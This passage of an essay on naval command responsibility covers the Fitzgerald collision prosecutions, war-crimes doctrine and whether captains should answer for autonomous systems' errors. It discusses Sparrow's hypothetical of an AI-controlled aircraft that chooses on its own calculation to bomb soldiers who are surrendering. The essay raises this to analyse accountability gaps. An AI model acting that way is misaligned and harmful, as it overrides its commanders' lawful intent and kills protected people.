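| Bryce Benson | Captain, in his cabin | Navy dropped the homicide charge in June 2018 and the rest in April 2019 |

The officer who held the preliminary hearing for Combs and Woodley advised against trying either. As USNI News (2018) reported, he thought doing a job badly was not inherently criminal. He also pointed out that Coppock, who bore responsibility for the collision, had received a light sentence.

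Benson gave up his right to such a hearing and prepared for trial. Admiral John Richardson, the Chief of Naval Operations, and his deputy had repeatedly said in public that the captain was at fault. According to Stars and Stripes, the judge ruled in December 2018 that these statements created at least the appearance of unlawful command influence, which is improper pressure by senior officers on military justice. He did not dismiss the charges, but he gave the defence more chances to question and reject potential jurors.

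A month later the judge disqualified Caldwell from overseeing the case. He found that Caldwell had used the mast of three other sailors to look for evidence against Benson (USNI News, 2019). The Navy then needed another very senior officer who had not taken a side, and it had few to choose from.

The Navy announced on 10 April 2019 that it was dropping the remaining charges. In its letter to the dead sailors' families, it cited only "legal reasons that impede the continued prosecution". The judge's two rulings probably explain the decision, though the Navy did not say so. Benson's trial never began, so no court decided whether he had been negligent, although Pyle describes him as "court-martialed". Navy Secretary Richard Spencer instead censured Benson and Combs (U.S. Navy, *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers*, 2019). The Navy let Benson retire on medical grounds that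 December, at his existing rank.

### Was it fair to Benson?

The censure letter called Benson "disengaged and removed" because he went to bed before a difficult passage. It said he had left an unprepared team on watch, had not allowed enough for its fatigue, and had not changed his orders to account for broken equipment. The Navy's investigation also concluded that the ship's leaders had failed to follow established procedures for preventing collisions, according to the summary published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017).

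Benson responded in an 18-page rebuttal, which Navy Times (2019) described. He accepted that a captain should answer for everything aboard but denied that his judgement had been poor. He wrote that he had spent more than 12 hours on the bridge that day, that everyone on watch was qualified, and that no captain can personally control everything at all times. The ship had more than 2,100 defects, and he did not think it sensible to issue a temporary order for each one.

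He is right that a captain has to sleep, but he chose to do so while his ship crossed a busy shipping lane, and the NTSB thought he should have put a more experienced officer on the bridge. He told investigators he knew his watch teams would be relatively inexperienced after most of a year in the shipyard. Yet the rebuttal calls that night's team one of the squadron's most experienced and capable. Both could be true if the whole squadron was short of experience. In that case he could hardly have picked a better team, but he had more reason to stay with the one he had.

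His point about the defects is weaker. He needed only enough orders to cover the few faults that could affect how the crew avoided other ships, not 2,100. Somebody had taped over a control button on one of the radars, though he wrote that nobody had told him it caused problems.

The best argument in Benson's favour is that other people had created much of the danger. His superiors had replaced training with missions and were partly responsible for the schedule that tired out his crew. A witness told ProPublica that Bennett had once shouted at Benson for asking for help with a fault. When members of Congress asked whether a captain could safely refuse to sail, Richardson said he would give such a captain a medal. Serving captains found this absurd, and Benson believed the Navy would have found someone else to take the ship out. Combs's lawyer similarly told NPR, in a story carried by KPBS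 (2019), that Combs had not set the pace of operations or chosen to sail with a poor radar.

These complaints don't clear the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy keeps publicly scapegoating former USS Fitzgerald CO for deadly 2017 collision* quotes the reply that blaming him "does not let the chain of command and 'Big Navy' off the hook". The Navy also relieved four of his superiors. People in two parts of the ship were ignoring his orders about nearby traffic, so the failure went beyond one officer's disobedience. That is a good reason to doubt how well he was running the ship, even after so short a time in command, and it seems enough to justify removing him.

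Charging the captain with homicide is much harder to justify. The prosecutor would have had to show that he was negligent in going to bed, and that his negligence was a cause of the deaths even though Coppock disobeyed an order that would probably have saved the ship. The captain's lawyer, Justin Henderson, complained to USNI News that the Navy kept insisting that captains are strictly liable for every risk but never tested this in court. The charges required proof of negligence, so the Navy was not formally claiming strict liability, but its admirals talked as if responsibility and guilt were the same thing.

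The prosecution may also have made other officers less willing to command. One told ProPublica that he would retire rather than take another ship. Another captain, Jean Marie Sullivan, accepted that she was responsible for her ship even while asleep but was shocked that the Navy would treat this as a crime.

### Loss of confidence

The Navy removes captains far more often than it prosecutes them. By June 2024, it had relieved 12 commanding officers that year, according to The Coronado Times (2024), which cited Military.com. Later that year, it fired the head of a San Diego school that trains officers for command.

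No comparable total seems to be available for 2026, but the removals have continued. Military.com's *Navy Commodore Relieved of Duties, First In Role To Lose Job* (2026) reported the year's first removal, in January, of a reservist in charge of a construction regiment. In February the Navy relieved the captains of two destroyers, USS Truxtun and USS Mason. Mason was taking part in a major exercise before deployment (The Washington Times, 2026). In June the Navy removed the leaders of a ship repair centre in Japan, 20 months after removing their predecessors (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In August it removed the commander of a medical unit in California.

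The Navy usually gives the same reason for removing a captain, a loss of confidence in the officer's ability to command, which Military Times (2026) calls "pro forma". The phrase protects the officer's privacy and lets an admiral act quickly when a crew may be in danger. But outsiders usually can't tell from it whether a captain lost the job over a subordinate's mistake, a failed inspection or personal misconduct. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strictly the Navy enforces Article 0802, and other captains can't learn much from them.

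### Why so few convictions?

After the two collisions in 2017, the Navy charged five officers, including the McCain's captain, with negligent homicide, but convicted none of them of that charge. The McCain's captain and Coppock pleaded guilty to dereliction, as did a senior enlisted sailor from the McCain. By June 2018, Caldwell had also overseen 18 nonjudicial punishments.

ProPublica found no other case in the Navy's modern history of a captain charged with homicide over a fatal accident. A Navy spokesman named the captain of USS Belknap, which was in a deadly collision in 1975, but ProPublica could find no public record of the charge. Even a captain who was personally in control may never face trial. In February 2001, Scott Waddle, captain of the submarine USS Greeneville, was directing a manoeuvre himself when the submarine surfaced under a Japanese fishery training ship, the Ehime Maru,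 and killed nine people. After a court of inquiry, he received a reprimand at an admiral's mast and retired.

Part of the explanation is that accidents at sea usually result from several people's mistakes, which makes it difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the captain's own carelessness caused a death. The Navy's tradition of holding captains responsible also makes prosecution harder. An admiral who says publicly that a captain is responsible for a collision may only be restating Article 0802, but a potential juror is likely to take this to mean that the captain is guilty.

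### War crimes and the commander

Command responsibility is a doctrine about war crimes, so it did not apply to Benson's case, which concerned a collision. Under the test that the Army lawyer Miller summarises in *Command Responsibility*, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known of their forces' crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent, report and punish them. Miller adds that commanders must look for reasonably available information, and that the doctrine applies at every level up to a country's leaders.

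Courts have not always agreed on the "should have known" standard, which lawyers often trace to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. Troops there murdered thousands of civilians and prisoners. Yamashita said he had not known about the murders and that American attacks had cut his communications. A commission of five American generals sentenced him to death, and in February 1946 the Supreme Court refused to intervene.

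The Court said that commanders have a duty to take whatever measures are within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians, and that a commission may try a commander for failing to do so. It declined to weigh the evidence or decide whether Yamashita had done enough. It also did not specify what a commander must have known, and its judgment contains no "should have known" test. Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that Yamashita was not even charged with knowing about the crimes.

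The commission had come closer to such a test, finding that a commander may be criminally liable when atrocities are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The US Army's 1956 manual on the law of land warfare then stated the test directly, making a commander responsible if he knew of the crimes or should have known through reports or other means.

### From the High Command case to the Rome Statute

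In the High Command case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers, including Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, and took a narrower view. It held that an officer is guilty only if he committed some "personal dereliction", not merely because of his place in the chain of command. If the charge is only poor supervision, his neglect must show such wanton disregard for his subordinates' actions that it amounts to acquiescence. The tribunal accepted that a high commander cannot follow every detail and may normally assume that subordinates will carry out their orders lawfully.

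The Army used an even narrower test on Captain Ernest Medina, whose soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai on 16 March 1968. At his court-martial in 1971, the judge told the jury that a commander is guilty only if he actually knows that his troops are committing or about to commit a war crime and wrongfully fails to act. Being nearby was not enough. The judge left out the alternative in the Army's manual, which also covered a commander who should have known. Medina denied knowing about the massacre while it was going on, and the jury acquitted him after about an hour.

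Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, brings that alternative back. A military commander is guilty if he or she knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that forces under his or her effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes or report them to the proper authorities. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The prosecutor must show that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

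The court has found Article 28 hard to apply. In 2016 it convicted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba over crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges overturned the conviction two years later, partly because the trial judges had not allowed enough for the limits on a commander whose troops were in another country.

The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and in 2002 it told the United Nations that it did not intend to join. American prosecutors normally charge US service members with ordinary military offences. The US statute on military commissions includes a "should have known" test for commanders, but those commissions try foreign enemy fighters.

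| Rule | What the commander must have known about the crime |
|---|---|
| Article 0802 (Navy rule, not a crime) | Nothing |
| Supreme Court in Yamashita, 1946 | The judgment does not say |
| High Command case, 1948 | Enough for the failure to act to amount to acquiescence |
| Judge's instructions in Medina's trial, 1971 | That troops were committing or about to commit it |
| Article 28 of the Rome Statute | Either the same, or enough that the commander should have known |

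Suppose a gunner on a destroyer shoots at shipwrecked survivors one night while the captain is asleep. If the captain had trained the crew properly and had no warning, he or she answers to the Navy for the shooting but is probably not a war criminal under any of these tests.

Now suppose a petty officer had reported a similar shooting a week earlier, and the report was still unread on the captain's desk. Under the standard in Medina's trial, the captain did not know and should go free. Under Article 28, a court could well decide that the captain should have known. Under the High Command test, the outcome would depend on why the report was unread. A captain who missed one message in a busy week has probably not acquiesced, but one who had told the crew to stop sending such reports probably has.

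## Holding a captain to account for a machine's mistake

When a gunner shoots at shipwrecked survivors, someone has committed a crime, and investigators can ask what the captain knew about it. If an unmanned boat's software fires on survivors by mistake, it may be that no one has committed a crime, but the Navy would still have to decide what to do about the officer in command of the boat.

### A trial set in 2026

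Pyle's 2019 paper opens with the imaginary trial of a captain in 2026. Everyone agrees that the captain did not make the fatal decision, and all her orders were meant to prevent it. A machine misidentified an approaching ship, misjudged what that ship was doing and held the captain's own ship on course without alerting her. Several of her crew died in the collision.

Pyle thinks the captain's duty is the same as if an officer had been on watch. A captain who uses an autonomous system still has to judge the conditions, choose suitable equipment and oversee it, much as a captain with a human watch has to study the route, approve the watchbill and check on the bridge. The Fitzgerald's captain answered for an officer who broke his rules, so Pyle sees no reason to ask less of a captain whose machine follows its program.

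Pyle doesn't think every mistake should lead to a conviction. She considers three possible grounds for one, of which the simplest is causation. People who use a tool to commit a crime are guilty of it, even if the tool did part of the work by itself. Pyle compares this to corporate crime, where courts punish the people who made the company act. Her military example is a captain who launches a helicopter in self-defence, after which the pilot attacks a civilian target by mistake. She writes that the captain's liability could be the same if the aircraft flew itself. It could, but the captain might well not be liable in either case, because sending an aircraft on a lawful mission is not a crime. Pyle also notes that a lack of intent, knowledge or control can be a very strong defence.

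The other grounds are dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, which don't require intent to harm. Even for these, Pyle expects that prosecutors would have to prove more than that the machine made a mistake.

### Adams, Baker and Cole

In a hypothetical case, the Navy lets software do the job of a destroyer's watch officer at night, but only when visibility is good and no more than ten other ships are within 12 miles. One night the software mistakes a container ship for a fishing boat, wrongly predicts that it will turn away, and doesn't wake the captain. The ships collide, and four sailors die. How much trouble the captain is in depends on what she did beforehand.

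Captain Adams left the system on with 25 ships in range because her watch officers were exhausted. An admiral would almost certainly relieve her. A prosecutor could prove dereliction fairly easily, without having to explain how the software works, because the limit was in writing and she knew about it.

Negligent homicide is harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that Adams's carelessness helped cause the deaths. Her lawyer might show that the software would have made the same mistake with only one ship in range, so the crowded water did not cause it. The prosecutor would reply that if Adams had respected the limit, an officer would have been on watch and might have seen the ship. If both are right, the court would have to decide whether it is enough that she broke the rule, or whether the deaths must also result from the danger the rule existed to prevent.

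Captain Baker stayed within the limits but ignored a known fault. Twice in the previous month, in daylight, the software had mistaken a container ship for a fishing boat, and each time an officer had corrected it and logged the error. Baker read the log, reported nothing and kept using the system at night. She would lose her command too. The dereliction charge would depend on whether she had a clear duty to report the fault or guard against it, which she probably did. The homicide charge would be stronger than the one against Adams, because she knew about the fault that killed her sailors.

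Pyle cites a 1953 case, *United States v. Flaherty*, that shows how much knowledge can matter. A driver's negligence had killed six soldiers, and an Army board overturned the conviction of the senior passenger. It held that a conviction required him to have actually known that the driver was being criminally negligent. For software, which can't be negligent, the nearest equivalent is a captain's knowledge of a fault. If Baker had reported the problem and the Navy had told her that an update fixed it, she would have had much less reason to expect a collision.

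Eight ships were in range on a clear night, the software was up to date, and nobody had reported any faults. Engineers later found that an unusual pattern of lights on the container ship's deck had caused an error that no test had revealed. Captain Cole neglected no duty, and a careful captain would have done nothing differently, so neither charge should succeed.

| Captain | Relief for loss of confidence | Dereliction of duty | Negligent homicide |
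|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: used the system outside its limits | Almost certain | Conviction likely | Possible, if breaking the limit helped cause the deaths |
| Baker: ignored a known fault | Almost certain | Conviction likely, if her duty was clear | Stronger than against Adams |
| Cole: used it correctly | Possible, but hard to justify | No basis | No basis |

An admiral could still relieve Cole of command, because relief requires no proof of an offence. Pyle sees this as an advantage because the Navy can hold somebody accountable when a conviction would be unjust. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise considers administrative accountability an overlooked way of dealing with these weapons.

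But a loss of confidence is a judgement about how an officer will command in future, and Cole's decision was sound. If the Navy removed her, other captains might decide to leave the system off, even on nights when it would be safer than a tired officer. Article 0802 requires Cole to answer for the collision, and an inquiry that heard her account and cleared her would satisfy that requirement.

Captains could also be held to account for not using a machine. Pyle suggests that the Navy could have charged the captain of USS Stark with failing to use the technology he had, and observes that a prosecution would have encouraged other captains to defer to machines.

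### Mistakes that officials expected

Pyle would make one exception to the commander's liability, for cases where a machine makes a predictable mistake and society had decided to accept the risk. Suppose tests had shown that the watch software would cause a fatal collision about once in 10,000 nights, and officials approved it because human officers did worse. Cole's collision would then be one that the officials had expected. Pyle would see any dispute about it as more about their policy than about the captain's decision.

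This is sensible, but the argument depends on society accepting the risk. In practice a small number of officials accept it, possibly on the basis of secret test results, and the public can hardly accept a risk it has never heard of. The figure is also an average over many nights. A captain can't tell from it whether tonight is suitable, so it shouldn't protect Adams.

Pyle's limit and the ordinary law of negligence also mean, together, that a captain who uses the machine properly should escape conviction. Her limit protects Cole if the mistake was predictable and officials accepted the risk, and Cole wasn't negligent if nobody could have predicted it. That result is fair to Cole but awkward, because perhaps nobody will stand trial for the deaths of four sailors. If a careless officer had been on watch, the Navy could have prosecuted the officer, as it did after the Fitzgerald collision.

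### The surrendering soldiers

A responsibility gap, as philosophers use the term, arises when a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. In the best-known example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, but it may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be tried for this war crime and rejects each candidate.

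Sparrow would blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. A system that learns may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after the children leave home.

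The commander seems a more natural choice. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does. At some point, he thinks, it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the deaths it causes.

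The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks a punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people can take seriously. The Navy could switch a machine off, but a victim's family would probably not feel that anyone had been punished.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons at all would be wrong. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, partly because the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

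Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose, because it concerns machines with something like beliefs and goals of their own. He treats existing autonomous weapons as similar to artillery. He also allows that some accidents in war leave nobody to blame, and he objects to a kind of weapon only if this is "typically" the case. If most fatal errors turn out to resemble Adams's or Baker's, a captain will usually be at fault and the objection will not apply, but it will be a serious one if most resemble Cole's.

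Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also suggests a solution. Children can make decisions in battle but are too young to bear full responsibility for them, and the adults who send them to fight don't fully control what they do. Sparrow says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible. But the law can punish adults for recruiting child soldiers without tracing each killing to an adult. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it. Legislators could similarly make it an offence, even before anyone is killed, to use a weapon without good reason to think its attacks will comply with the laws of war.

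People also kill the wrong targets without committing a crime. The Vincennes killed all 290 people aboard an airliner, and nobody faced a court-martial. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses this sort of comparison to object to the argument from accountability gaps, and he expects machines to be more accurate than people because they lack human biases and emotions. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, disputes that such gaps are inevitable. Heller's comparison shows that Sparrow's problem isn't unique to machines, but it's a poor reason to add more cases in which nobody is to blame, unless the machines also make such deaths rarer.

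### Tool or subordinate?

Some military lawyers deny that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. They argue that a commander is always directly accountable for every weapon and tactic the force uses, and that an autonomous weapon is a complicated tool whose user is responsible for what it does.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman gives the example of the Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s. It sat underwater and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The Navy claimed that the mine could distinguish the sound of a Soviet attack submarine from other traffic. Like any such system, it must have made some mistakes, but commanders decided where and when to lay the mines and could keep them away from busy shipping routes. Because commanders controlled most of the danger, it was fair to blame them if they used the mines badly.

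Sparrow finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon like an artillery shell, since its makers advertise it as more reliable. But there is no contradiction, because a weapon can miss less often than artillery and still make mistakes that no gunner would expect. The comparison to a tool weakens when the danger depends mostly on how the software interprets what it detects, and less on where the commander puts the weapon.

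Schieman also thinks that responsibility in war is always shared between those who kill and those who send them. He describes Steven Green, a US Army private in Iraq who joined other soldiers in raping and murdering a 14-year-old girl, and who shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the crimes, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman compares Green's lack of moral understanding to that of a capable but morally limited weapon. He blames Green's leaders for keeping him on duty, which does not lessen Green's own guilt.

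The example is persuasive, but Green's leaders, like Baker, had plenty of warning. Cole had none, so it has little bearing on her case. Sparrow worries about treating commanders unfairly. Schieman is inclined to reply "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That might justify making Cole explain herself in public, but it would be a bad reason to send her to prison.

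Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for a robot's actions. This solution suits the Navy well because it already knows who commands each ship. Leveringhaus objects that a machine has no place in a chain of command, which links people who can give orders, ask questions and refuse. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to use command responsibility to show that there are no responsibility gaps.

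### A war crime needs a criminal

Leveringhaus has a good legal point. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is guilty because forces under his or her control committed crimes. Most war crimes require a certain state of mind, and a machine has none that the law recognises. If an armed unmanned boat mistakes a lifeboat for an attacker and kills the survivors aboard, the boat has not committed a crime, so there is no crime that the captain failed to prevent.

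Command responsibility still applies to the people who work with the machine. A petty officer who deliberately sets the boat to attack lifeboats has committed a war crime, and investigators can ask what the captain knew. A captain who orders the attack is directly guilty, so the prosecutor doesn't need to rely on command responsibility.

The difficult case is a captain who means no harm but takes a bad risk, such as sending an autonomous boat into an area full of lifeboats without checking how it responds to them. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), criminal liability requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to show when a machine behaves unpredictably because it has learned something odd, misread a sensor or broken down. Liability is even harder to establish under the Rome Statute, which generally requires both intent and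 knowledge.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. Both normally require a crime by somebody else, so lawmakers would have to change that requirement for the rules to cover acts by machines.

The US Navy needs such a reform less. Dereliction of duty depends on what the captain failed to do, not on whether a subordinate committed a crime, so the Navy could charge the captain who sent the boat among the lifeboats. The survivors' families might still find this a poor substitute, because a conviction for neglecting a duty doesn't establish that anyone was wrongly killed.

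### When it happens again

Miller accepts that a commander isn't liable for a completely unforeseeable failure, but thinks a failure can be unforeseeable only once. He compares an autonomous weapon to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault and hits a civilian building. The commander reasonably relied on the bomb, so the attack probably didn't violate the laws of war. The commander must then make sure someone investigates. If the commander does nothing and keeps using the bombs where they might malfunction, the next accident is foreseeable and could be a crime.

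Miller extends this to a definition of "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Diplomats have long argued about whether the law should require such control, without agreeing on what it means. Miller would define it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do, limit at least where and when it operates, and have someone find out why it did something unexpected.

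How much more control the commander needs depends on the situation. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks but misidentifies targets slightly more often than a person would. On a road far from any town, limits on when and where it operates might be enough. Close to a town, the commander might also have to mark areas where the weapon may not fire, or have a person supervise it. If jamming could cut the supervisor off, the commander should decide beforehand whether the weapon will stop attacking if that happens.

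This works well for the invented collision. After Cole's accident, the Navy would discover that the lights had confused the software and would warn every ship that used it. A captain who ignored the warning would be in Baker's position.

Unforeseeable failures can happen more than once, because software that has learned from examples can fail in many ways. Knowing that a system misreads deck lights doesn't help a captain foresee that it will also misread a ship under tow. The second failure may also happen on another ship, whose captain has never heard of the first. That captain "should have known" only if the Navy passed the information on, which it often failed to do after earlier collisions.

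Investigators also have to explain why the system acted as it did. Miller warned in 2021 that this was difficult, and perhaps impossible, for some AI systems. Without an explanation, he thinks, commanders would have to use a weapon much less or give it up. The records also matter at a captain's trial, because if nobody can tell whether a known fault or a new one caused the collision, a prosecutor can't tell whether the captain's case is like Baker's or Cole's.

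### Choosing who will answer

Filler attributes the responsibility gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He writes that a captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision still loses her command, because command can't be separated from responsibility. He sees no reason for this to change when she delegates to a machine. He thinks nobody should use a system they can't reliably understand in the situation at hand, and that anyone who does is culpable for authorising it.

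Filler is right that an institution can always decide who must answer. The Navy has done so in Article 0802, and it could appoint somebody to answer for every unmanned vessel. But a regulation can't settle who deserves blame. Filler and Sparrow are partly talking about different things. Filler wants an identified person who has to account for the result, while Sparrow wants to know whether it's fair to treat that person as guilty.

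Some philosophers have suggested closing the responsibility gap by having a sufficiently senior person agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does, even without any other connection to it. New captains already do something similar when they sign the Charge of Command. Cole's signature is a good reason to expect an explanation from her, but it doesn't make her negligent, and a court-martial couldn't convict her on that basis.

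Filler also argues that a captain who can't explain when and why a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a contributor considers it unrealistic to expect every commander to understand how AI systems work, especially since some unpredictability may be useful in battle, and therefore questions whether the traditional standard of command responsibility is still fair.

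The two can be partly reconciled. Cole should know that the software can confuse a container ship with a fishing boat, if anyone has discovered this, but she doesn't have to know how it processes an image. If the Navy never taught its captains what the testers knew, most of the blame should go to the people who withheld the information.

### Which reasons need a human subordinate

Pyle considers her critics' objection that a captain answers for sailors partly because he or she influences how they use their freedom, through training, example and trust, but may have almost no such influence over software. The strength of this objection depends on which of the usual reasons for strict responsibility one has in mind.

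Somebody has to control the use of force and make sure it serves the state's purposes, whether a gunner or a computer fires the weapon. If anything, the captain's duty is heavier with a machine, because it won't refuse an order to fire on a lifeboat.

A captain can protect a crew only if there are people aboard, but those people don't have to be the ones on watch. The sailors asleep on Cole's ship depended on her decision to use the software just as they would have depended on her choice of watch officer.

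Sailors may trust a captain who answers for everything, including the equipment, but part of that trust is between the captain and the person who made the mistake. A lieutenant whose captain takes the blame for an honest error is likely to be loyal afterwards and to report the next problem sooner, but taking the blame for software brings neither benefit. The crew might also resent seeing a good captain lose her job over a fault that nobody knew about.

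Of the reasons for holding captains to account, the incentive to train and check weakens most when the mistake is a machine's. After a lieutenant's mistake, other captains can question their own officers and teach them better. After a software mistake, they can stay within the software's limits, report faults, practise taking over from it or switch it off. These steps would have prevented the collisions under Adams and Baker, but the only one that would have helped Cole was leaving the system off, on a night when she had every reason to use it.

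### Designers, officials and admirals

Green's case suggests that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's, though people often talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide. His leaders were negligent, but that didn't make him any less guilty. The Navy can therefore look at everyone else's responsibility for a collision without first deciding how much to subtract from the captain's.

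*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* recommends looking at the decision to launch a weapon in the context of all the decisions that led up to it. In Filler's rough division, developers are responsible for foreseeable weaknesses in the design, operators for using the system sensibly in context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it.

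It may be hard to make designers answer in court. If a machine is badly programmed, Pyle would hold the programmer or the person who wrote the requirements responsible. But many teams build a complex system, and a fault can result from how its parts interact. The families of Cole's sailors also generally can't sue the government, because of a 1950 Supreme Court decision on deaths that arise from military service.

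In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned, the Court gave manufacturers some protection too. A manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This resembles Sparrow's view that a manufacturer who admits a weapon's limits passes responsibility to the people who use it. It's unclear how the test would apply to software that has learned to recognise ships from examples, because nobody may have specified precisely how it should do so.

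Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that AI will challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" systems did not, and that the theory of command responsibility will need to shift. One possible change would be to make the officials who approved a weapon liable, instead of the commander, for violations of the laws of war that those officials could have foreseen. This would fit well with Pyle's limit, because the people who accepted a risk would answer for it.

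But it could also weaken a captain's reason to check whether an approved weapon suits the local traffic, unless the captain remained liable for using the weapon badly. The officials would also have to be identifiable. Directive 3000.09 usually supplies the names of those who approved an autonomous weapon, but it would not require anyone's signature for Cole's watch software, which isn't a weapon.

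Superiors are easier to hold to account. Suppose an admiral had ordered every destroyer to use the watch software at night to free sailors for other work, and Adams had objected in writing that her route was too crowded. Pyle thinks a commander may be less responsible, or share responsibility, if higher authority insisted on using a machine against the commander's advice. Miller adds that a senior commander who gave a false picture of a weapon's reliability might face discipline for poor training. The junior commander would still be liable for anything they should have known.

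Superiors can also protect themselves by knowing too little. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, so that people below them are held accountable instead. A written objection from Adams would make it harder for her admiral to make such a claim.

### Whom people blame

Public opinion also matters, because Congress and the press put pressure on admirals after a fatal accident. In 2019 Bertram Malle and colleagues published three survey studies in which participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to choose whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack.

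Of the participants, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, but only 51% were about the drone. So Sparrow is right that many people are reluctant to blame a machine, though many others aren't. Those who were willing to judge applied the same standard to the AI system, the drone and the human pilot, and more than 80% said that the missile should be launched. But they distributed blame differently. The researchers attributed this to people seeing the pilot more readily than the machines as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify the decision.

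In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame in hypothetical cases where a car with two drivers, one of whom could correct the other, killed a pedestrian. In some cases, one of the drivers was a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

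If people judged collisions at sea in the same way, they would be fairly lenient with Cole, because only the software had failed. Adams and Baker had made mistakes of their own, so the public might give too little attention to the software and the people who built it. A jury of naval officers could react differently because, unlike the participants in these studies, they have spent their careers under Article 0802.
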